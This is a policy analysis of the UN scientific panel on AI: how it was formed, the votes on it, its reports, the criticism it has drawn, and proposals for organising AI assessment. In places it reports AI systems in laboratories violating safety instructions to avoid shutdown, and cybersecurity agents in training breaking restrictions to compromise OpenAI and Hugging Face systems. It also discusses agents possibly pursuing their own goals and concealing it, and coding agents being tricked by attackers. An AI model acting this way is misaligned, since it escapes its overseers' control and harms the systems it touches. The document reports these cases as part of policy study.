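Governments also argued over who should run the secretariat. Under the zero draft, it would have drawn on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Oweke writes that states were unwilling to give the job to the digital office and turned to a wider group of UN agencies that deal with AI, which are listed in the UN General Assembly's third revision. The arrangement changed less than they wanted, since the digital office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel.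 The secretariat may also give "substantive support" at the panel's request, although governments had meant to limit the UN to administration and logistics. It does not direct the scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

The resolution does not specify how the panel should write its reports, including who drafts and reviews them, whether members vote, and what happens to a member who disagrees. Member states decide such matters in the climate and biodiversity panels, but for the AI panel they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to work out the rules as well as apply them.

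The panel's members had little time before the first Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026, they first met on 3 March, and the Dialogue opened on 6 July. According to Oweke, most of them did not know how the UN works, and they met mainly online. A week before the appointment, participants at a UN Foundation meeting called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). Written rules matter more when no government checks the text, because sceptical readers have little else by which to judge it. Resolution 79/325 does not entitle dissenting members to have their objections printed, whereas the AI Safety Report's rules give its advisers that right.

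### Forty people out of 2,600

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. The digital office, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the candidates and now also staff the secretariat. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026.

The UN scientific panel on AI has 19 women and 21 men, and nearly half of its members come from developing regions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from countries including Iran, Israel, Senegal and Uganda. Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest states in the world, has as many members as Japan.

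The United States and China each have two members, the most the rules allow. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist. The American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor who studies how computers can capture the meaning of sentences. Neither American works for a technology company, so the four members with main jobs at large American technology companies must have been chosen as nationals of other countries. The nationality limit restricts American citizens on the panel much more than it restricts American companies.

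In September 2025, before any members had been chosen, Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that the panel could lose credibility before its first report if the selection looked political. One government, Ukraine, raised such a complaint. It supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said his close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, created a potential conflict of interest.

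The General Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained. On 12 February, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia also abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and the American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

### The American objection

The General Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the US delegate calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Newsday, which names the delegate as Lauren Lovelace,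 reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the panel's members had been chosen.

The charge of overreach is the weakest of these. The panel may not even recommend policy, let alone regulate. The United States also let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. It evidently could have objected, because at the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against. Its policy may have hardened after that, as the order to leave the IPCC came the following January.

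The worry about authoritarian influence deserves more attention, although no government can change the text. A government would have to work through the one or two of the forty members it might hope to sway. The objection would have been much stronger against the Plenary on AI, which other Western states had helped to defeat. Still, members' "personal capacity" is a legal status, and an expert whose career depends on a state institution may hesitate to sign a sentence that the state dislikes. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member was a version of this worry, and the United States could have objected to particular members in the same way without rejecting the panel.

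The United States' objection about transparency had limited merit. The UN published the selection criteria and the number of applicants. But the criteria, which included outstanding expertise and a mix of disciplines, geography and gender, left a great deal of room for discretion when only about one applicant in 65 was chosen.

Most later speakers did not address these arguments. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all, a point repeated in the bloc's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). Mexico said much the same. Spain's delegate came closest to a reply, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence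 and handling disagreements.

### Consent to the members without consent to the text

Chatham House noted that both supporters and critics quickly called the panel an "IPCC for AI". The nickname fits the panel's subject matter better than its procedure, because governments approved only the list of authors, five months before there was any text to read.

The vote gives the panel a narrow kind of legitimacy. A government that voted for the list can hardly complain later that a few rich countries picked the experts, as Agarwal and Narain could about the emissions figures in 1991. But each state had one vote on the whole list of forty names, and voting for it does not imply agreement with any finding. Thompson's argument about the assent of opponents does not apply, because in February 2026 the panel had no findings for opponents to accept.

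Agreement among the members themselves is more informative. If experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorse a sentence about the risks of AI, a reader has some reason to think it does not serve one side. The strength of that reason depends on whether the experts judged the evidence for themselves and whether the panel's rules let a dissenter be heard.

The main argument for giving governments no say over the text is that they then cannot remove what they dislike, as a few countries did with the climate panel's figures in Berlin in 2014. Many such disputes would make a yearly report on AI unworkable. The American vote against the panel strengthens the argument, because if reports had needed unanimous approval, a government that opposed the panel's existence could have taken a seat and blocked every one.

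The opposing argument is that no government has to endorse the panel's report. A minister can praise the report and ignore it, without having to explain why the government now disputes a sentence it accepted last year. Officials also lose a reason to study the subject, and Ripert thought such study had mattered for the climate convention. A government's formal role in the UN AI panel is a diplomat's vote in New York and a chance to speak once or twice a year.

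To get some of that commitment without the delays, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that a council of 40 member states approve the annual report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. Under that rule, the countries that objected in Berlin could have added footnotes, and the figures would probably have stayed.

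The proposal would have protected the text better than the climate panel's procedure does, and it might well have led more governments to read it. But it would have bound mainly the governments that already agreed. An outvoted state could have pointed to its footnote, and the 153 states without a seat would not have approved anything. Approval creates the strongest commitment when reluctant governments have to give it, but they will do so only if they can hold out for changes, and no voting rule avoids this problem. The UN also gave up fairly little by dropping approval, judging by how four governments treated the climate panel's 1.5°C report after approving it.

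Governments kept one form of control over the panel. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, although the members' terms run until February 2029. The panel will have had time for about two annual reports before that session. No state can delete a sentence from these reports, but the members know that a majority of states could end the panel.

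## What the UN panel has published and how states used it

The UN AI panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its members first met and five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It published two thematic briefs later that year, in September and November. Governments had voted for the panel's members before it published anything, so their reactions to these publications are the first evidence of whether that support extends to the panel's work.

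### A broad report, written quickly

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote the preliminary report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on the content. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the ITU. The panel calls the report a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation will come after publication, whereas for the AI Safety Report it came before.

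The report covers seven subjects. One finding from each gives an idea of the range.

| Subject | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and future trends | Top scores on a test designed to be very hard for AI rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Pupils in Türkiye did 48% better in maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, but did worse when tested later |
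| Economy | Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI lost ground in employment, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security and environment | Attackers could trick widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI systems tuned to persuade were as convincing as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation from or into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis |
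| Governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure their real effects |

The panel's central warning, on its web page *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Most governments may find more use in its findings on how concentrated computing power and model development are. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel argues that a country that relies on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over the technology's safeguards and how well it suits local needs. The 2026 AI Safety Report had dropped its section on this divide.

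The panel also lists questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies, how AI will change labour markets, and how much it helps non-state groups misuse biology and chemistry. Evidence is also thin on AI's environmental harm, its supply chain, its effects on society and whether governance instruments work. Much of the economic research draws on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live, a warning that a report by researchers from a few rich countries could easily have left out.

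The report shows signs of haste. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives the year as 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. The panel's website offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so officials who read neither language have only the less careful version.

### "Broad, but not unilateral"

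In a disclaimer at the front of the report, the members "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". According to the disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point, and the report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

The wording removes much of the information that agreement among experts from rival countries might have carried, though forty people from different disciplines could hardly have agreed on everything in four months. Any member may reject any given sentence, and the report has no footnotes or minority statements to show which members disagree with what. The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The report sets out conflicting studies and forecasts, especially on the economy, but not the disagreements among its own members.

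### Two accounts of control over AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the UN panel cites, found that current systems lacked the ability to escape human control, although they were getting better at the relevant skills. The panel's preliminary report states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain more freedom to act, that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It omits the Safety Report's finding that current systems lacked the ability to escape, so a minister who reads only the UN text will not learn whether today's systems could do so.

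The UN panel's report and the AI Safety Report both use research on AI systems' time horizons. The UN panel writes that the best systems can "accomplish" increasingly long software tasks of certain kinds, and that the maximum length doubles every four to seven months. It doesn't mention that the measure is based on a 50% success rate, which the AI Safety Report had carefully distinguished from reliable performance.

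Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of evidence gaps. The omission may mean little, since the panel offers the list only as a set of examples. Still, researchers disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is, and an official would want to know that.

The preliminary report is better on how agents affect existing rules. Oversight usually relies on an identifiable person approving each important step, and the panel points out that agents can cause harm without such a person. It asks how liability and incident reporting should work in that case, and notes that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the result. A ministry of justice can start on these questions without understanding how models are trained.

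In places the panel comes close to making recommendations, which its mandate forbids. It describes agents as a change that "demands action" and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The second suggestion will not reassure readers who already think the UN wants a larger role in AI.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

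Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity broke through restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The panel's July report had relied largely on laboratory evidence for its warnings about control, but the panel now had a case from outside the laboratory.

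The panel offers two explanations for the incident. The more comforting one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices that would have prevented the breach. The other, which worries the panel more, is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, so that they break safety instructions on purpose and conceal it. Better network security would not fix that, because a more capable agent might understand the new defences and plan around them. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio argued that other observations of such goals also support the second explanation. Those observations matter because one incident cannot show how often training produces such goals.

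The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It concludes only that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It also says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, but recommends none of their methods. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses less restrained language, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It came out in the week when heads of government were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

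The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates. The label means only that the text had skipped the UN's usual editing, which mostly covers language and format. Briefs also get a lighter scientific review than the annual report, as Oweke had noted before any existed. This matters more, because even the annual report had little outside review. For a government deciding what to ask of AI companies that autumn, a rough account in September was probably more useful than a polished one the following May. But a rough account needs a visible record of corrections, and the panel's plan to keep earlier versions online beside the current one is a sensible start.

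### The brief on capacity-building

The November brief dealt with capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Developing countries had pressed for this throughout the talks on the panel. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that more than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the Geneva meeting, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

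The two briefs therefore serve different readers. Few governments can do much about how OpenAI trains its agents, but nearly all have to decide whether to pay for local data or train their own regulators. If the panel wrote only about the most advanced systems, it would soon have little to offer the majority of governments that created it.

Neither subject was among the July report's examples of future briefs, which included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, so the panel evidently keeps its agenda open. It also wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer resembles the channel for governments' suggestions that negotiators had removed. The ozone panels take questions from governments without losing credibility, but they work under published rules about who may answer.

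### Interests, donors and disagreement

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most thorough criticism two days after the panel presented its report. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust, but it does not accuse anyone of bias. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

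The panel did not publish its members' declarations of interest with the report. A passage on open AI models, for example, names products from companies in several countries, and a reader cannot tell whether anyone with a stake in one of them helped to write it. The report names the panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or any conditions. The donors are also an awkward group for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms. (Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, discloses that it has received Omidyar money too.)

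Tucker and colleagues ask that each member publicly declare their interests. The ozone panels already publish such declarations, but the climate panel keeps its authors' declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues also ask for a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can exclude people from a topic, and for pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular product. They want the secretariat separated from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote. They also want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views.

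Tucker and colleagues note that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, then relies on results from developers or groups close to them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the figures on task length come from METR and many of the test scores come from the research group Epoch AI, and neither builds advanced models. The criticism applies much better to the report's account of AI and cybersecurity, which relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its own Mythos model, although Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied some of the figures from its own work. The panel could have said which findings an outsider had confirmed.

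Two other objections are weaker. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports, but the resolution gives governments no say over the text, and according to the disclaimer, the panel had full discretion over it. They also think the report puts catastrophic risks ahead of the harms AI already causes. The report does give the most advanced systems a prominent place, but it also has long passages on neglected languages, sexual deepfakes, children's rights and chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. This second objection would apply better to the September brief.

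In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel report's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", which mentions neither objectives nor designers. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act later restored the idea that people design a system's autonomy. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the panel's wording into their policies and overlook the companies responsible.

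The comparison shows a real shift in the definition, and others may well adopt a definition from the UN. But Salvaggio also quotes the panel's finding that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, which clearly places responsibility on people. Salvaggio attributes the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk without showing that Bengio wrote it. The OECD had removed the mention of humans setting the objectives three years earlier, in a text unrelated to the panel.

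The panel has said little publicly in response to its critics. In its report, it says that each member has promised, under the UN's general rules for experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover a member's shares, grants or employer. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties could bias a panel in more than one direction, since the two companies compete and the panel had just published a brief that embarrassed one of them. As of early December, the panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations, or any rules on dissent or on excluding a member from a topic.

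### What governments said in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its report in plenary. Its co-chairs declined to add policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence.

Many governments welcomed the panel as an institution. The European Union's speaker stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. Before the panel's report came out, the UAE had told the panel that the world badly needed more neutral and accurate information, and that it was proud to have an Emirati as a member. The report was not yet available, so this praise was for the panel's membership and working methods.

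China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building, in remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The state news agency covered the report respectfully. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Later that month in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. China thus supports the UN's work on AI while also building its own institution.

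The United States had voted against the panel in February but sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his speech as a rejection of any global framework. He gave it six days before the panel's report came out, so it cannot have been a response to the report's findings.

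The Dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote up the result themselves. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone, which gives the UN a distinctive role in bringing everyone together.

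One phrase in the summary, that countries need "capacity, not access alone", closely matches an argument in the panel's report. The panel's warning about safeguards and its findings on the control of agents do not appear in any of the four areas. The co-chairs were recording what they had heard, so even the matching wording does not commit any state.

### The vote in November

Later that autumn Russia proposed a resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft supported the work of the panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, EconoTimes reported on 25 November in *UN committee approves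 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

In February only two states voted against the panel's members. The 55 additional votes against the Russian-sponsored resolution don't show that more states have turned against the panel. EU countries voted for the members and defended the panel's independence throughout, so they more likely objected to the resolution's sponsor or to other parts of the text. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as a contest, saying that the resolution's supporters want a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).

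The vote shows that universal appointment gives a panel little protection from the politics around it. Support for the panel was close to consensus in February. Nine months later, a resolution supporting it won votes from fewer than half of the UN's members, although nothing the panel had published seems to have caused the change.

### Citation without movement

Governments have praised, quoted and made room for the panel's work, but it is harder to find one that changed its position because of it. The European Union wanted independent science both before and after the report. China asked for capacity-building in February and again in July. The United States strongly opposed multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A year later, a week after the brief on the Hugging Face incident,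 The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States still saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN.

The best evidence of influence comes from a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers. Participants thought that the July report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. If so, the panel has widened what delegations talk about, which is often how an assessment first gains influence. But "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was already one of the four themes on the Geneva agenda, so delegations would have discussed safety anyway. Other participants found the exchanges in Geneva abstract.

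Five months is also a short time for positions to change. The climate panel's first report came out two years before governments signed a convention, and the IPBES assessment came out three years before the biodiversity framework. The UN AI panel has no such negotiation to inform. Its next opportunity to inform states is the second Dialogue. United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces that meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with the panel's next annual report as its scientific basis. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue currently has no mandate for further sessions after that.

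## Whether one body or two should do the work

In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended that the world have two reports on AI, one from the UN and one from independent scientists. It now has two, but the UN's report is very different from the one they proposed. Other researchers wanted a single body or a different division of the work.

### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single report could satisfy everyone who needs to accept it. A report on the risks of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, a group in which they include China and France as well as poorer countries. A report on every aspect of the technology would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might complain that other subjects were crowding out the risks. Independent scientists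 can keep up with research that never appears in journals, but governments take more notice of findings they helped to produce.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed giving the two jobs to different bodies. The UN would spend several years on each broad report about AI's risks and benefits, with governments involved throughout, as in the climate panel. Officials would learn the subject and get to know one another, which Pouget and colleagues consider valuable in itself. A group of academics would report on advanced AI at least once a year, as the AI Safety Report does. Governments might endorse this group's list of questions but would otherwise have little say, so the group could attempt forecasts that governments would be tempted to politicise.

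The yearly report needed a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates. They define robustness as the ability to keep working during disputes that involve the host, its members or its funders.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
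| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The British and American institutes had attracted top technical staff, but in 2024 only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up an institute, and China was not among them. The OECD was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council has members worldwide but often raises money project by project, so it would depend on whoever paid for the report. The institutes' "strong" rating for robustness now looks too high. It was based on the assumption that a small group of mostly friendly countries doing technical work would avoid dramatic disputes, but the American government has since refused to sign the AI Safety Report.

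Pouget and colleagues also suggested ways to link the two reports. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the yearly report as an input to its own work. The two bodies could give each other observer status, hold joint events and share advisers or staff. These links would give the UN more technical depth and the scientists a hearing from governments that had no part in their report.

Tying the reports too closely would be dangerous for both. If the scientists had to wait for a UN process before publishing, they would publish more slowly, and pressure to make the two texts agree could change their findings. A UN report that relied only on the scientists' work might offend governments left out of that work. A good report can also influence the UN without formal links to it. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that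 the British government commissioned and published in 2006.

So far the visible links between the two AI reports are informal. The UK government reserves a seat for the UN on the AI Safety Report's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, appears in the first full edition's list of authors. But when the UN addresses on its website whether its panel duplicates other work, it contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". It does not mention the AI Safety Report, which has come out every year since 2024.

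### The design they warned against

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still miss the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. A year later governments chose something close to that, a yearly report by 40 individuals whose text no government approves. (Pouget and colleagues did concede that if there could be only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the most workable.)

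The warning about dilution has proved partly right. The UN panel's July report covered seven subjects and left out important qualifications about AI agents that the AI Safety Report had included. But the panel then devoted its first thematic brief entirely to loss of control.

On legitimacy, the warning was too pessimistic about how many governments the panel would involve, and probably right about how committed they would be. Four times as many governments voted for the panel's members as have an adviser on the AI Safety Report. But their officials did not work on the text, and if Ripert was right about the climate panel, doing that work makes governments more willing to negotiate.

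The slower UN report would have had its own serious drawback. The biodiversity platform takes about three years to complete an assessment, according to Oweke. On that schedule, a panel that first met in March 2026 would report in 2029, after the first two Global Dialogues and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

### One body with a council of states

Morse and colleagues tried to get both speed and government involvement from a single UN body with three layers.

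| Layer | Members | Main decisions | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years | Approves the experts and the annual report | Three times a year |
| Expert committee | 15–20 experts with no current ties to industry or government | Chooses the working groups' members and drafts the annual report | Monthly |
| Four working groups | 15–20 specialists each, no more than three with ties to industry | Write a report every six months, and special reports when needed | Every two weeks |

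The working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. A member of the expert committee would chair each group, with an experienced organisation as vice-chair. Morse and colleagues suggested the British institute that hosts the AI Safety Report as vice-chair of the group on risks. This would keep the two reports coordinated and make them easier to merge later.

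A working group could publish its draft as soon as its members had approved it, before the council of states saw it. If the council later weakened a finding, anyone could compare the two versions, as they could with the charts that governments deleted in Berlin.

The design also handles industry better than the UN panel. Specialists from companies could join the working groups, where their knowledge is most useful, but not the committee that writes the annual report. Separate councils for industry and civil society would comment on drafts, and each could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed. On the UN panel, the four members who work at technology companies have the same say over the final text as the other members.

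But the design would need 75 to 100 experts, and the UN panel has 40 and no new money from the UN budget. The experts would also have to find time for the work. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most of the panel's members had been attending two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

Another weakness is that the expert committee would have to agree on the annual report by consensus. Morse and colleagues hoped to make this easier by including every credible position, but experts can also disagree about which positions are credible. Under the UN panel's simpler rule, according to Bengio, members could not veto the finished report, but they could refuse to sign off on it and have their disagreement stated at the end. Nobody refused, but a member who objected to one sentence still had to accept or reject the whole report.

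Pouget and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to combining the two jobs, which is that an organisation running both a political and a scientific process may find it hard to keep politics out of the science. Publishing drafts early would make interference visible, but scientists who expect a fight in the council might still soften a draft in advance, as some climate authors have done.

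### Other ways to divide the work

Bommasani separates three jobs: producing evidence, gathering it and building agreement among researchers. In Bommasani's view, the AI Safety Report does the best job of gathering evidence, but nobody was building agreement before the UN panel existed. Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take on that role.

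The conference would start with three trials. A standing group would work on disputed questions all year. For one year, a special track would invite surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of conflicting studies. The conference would also hold debates and poll researchers before and after the event. The questions might include which tests of AI models governments should trust and whether rules should apply above a certain amount of computing power. The Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, but researchers disagree on whether such figures are a good guide to risk.

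Bommasani expects critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work, and replies that people with opposite views of the future can still agree on how to measure something. For example, the AI Safety Report found broad agreement that experts should judge the risk of openly released models by how much the models add to existing dangers, even though experts disagree about the amount.

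Such work would help both AI reports, which can describe agreement among scientists but have little time to create it. It would do less to persuade governments. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if it reflects expertise and scientists can easily take part, whereas a diplomat would also ask what role governments played. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI industry funding. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage this, but a government that already distrusts American companies may not be convinced.

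A different proposal separates collecting data from assessing it. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University suggests that observatories at the OECD and UNESCO measure AI risks in as many countries as possible, using the same metrics every year. Alternatively, national bodies could assess their own countries and report to the UN. The UN panel could then check whether risks fall after governments adopt a policy. National reports would vary in quality and some would be late, but they could fill gaps in the evidence on poorer countries, which neither AI report can do by reviewing existing research.

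The newest proposal is for the AI summits, where governments discuss the evidence. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) recommends two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat and additional technical meetings. Its 14 authors fear that wider public participation will otherwise come at the expense of sustained work on advanced AI. They include Bengio, Morse, Trager and Lall, so people behind the AI Safety Report and the single-body design now favour some division of labour, at least for summits. A permanent summit secretariat might also be well suited to host the AI Safety Report.

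### What a delay costs

The argument for a separate fast report depends on how quickly findings go out of date. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. A chart in the panel's report shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with 6.6 months before that.

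| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | 11.3 times |
| 4.6 months | 1.35 times | 6.1 times | 8.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |

Suppose the best system can handle one-hour tasks when the authors stop taking in new evidence. At the recent rate of progress, that limit will have risen to about 81 minutes if they publish two months later, and to about six hours if they take a year. An official who reads "one hour" would be slightly misinformed after two months but badly misinformed after a year.

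Writing reports quickly solves only part of the problem, because officials keep using each one until the next appears. If a yearly report has a two-month cut-off, its evidence is 14 months old by the time its successor comes out, and the one-hour figure should by then be more than eight hours. A mid-year update with the same cut-off would limit the age of the evidence to eight months and the growth to a factor of about 3.3. In June, the European Union's speaker told the UN panel that AI was developing faster than annual reports and asked about assessments in between.

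The figure would be useless on a five-year cycle, the shortest the climate panel normally manages. Even if the doubling time were seven months, task length would grow about 380-fold over those five years if the trend lasted.

The rate also depends on the measure. The table uses the 50% time horizon, whereas the AI Safety Report's stricter measure rose a little more than threefold in a year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. A system that can handle tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as useful or dangerous.

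### Which findings go out of date

Test scores go out of date about as fast as task lengths. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by the time of the UN panel's report. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, put it at 94% by September. Once scores are this high, researchers can no longer use the test to tell a very capable system from an even better one, and they need a new test.

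Statements about what AI cannot do are the most dangerous to leave uncorrected. The UN panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers at certain research tasks of up to two hours, but that their success rates fall on eight-hour tasks. It calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because systems have improved since the tests. The two-hour finding will probably remain true, but the eight-hour finding may already be false. Similarly, the AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot escape human control needs checking far more often than its description of how such an escape might happen.

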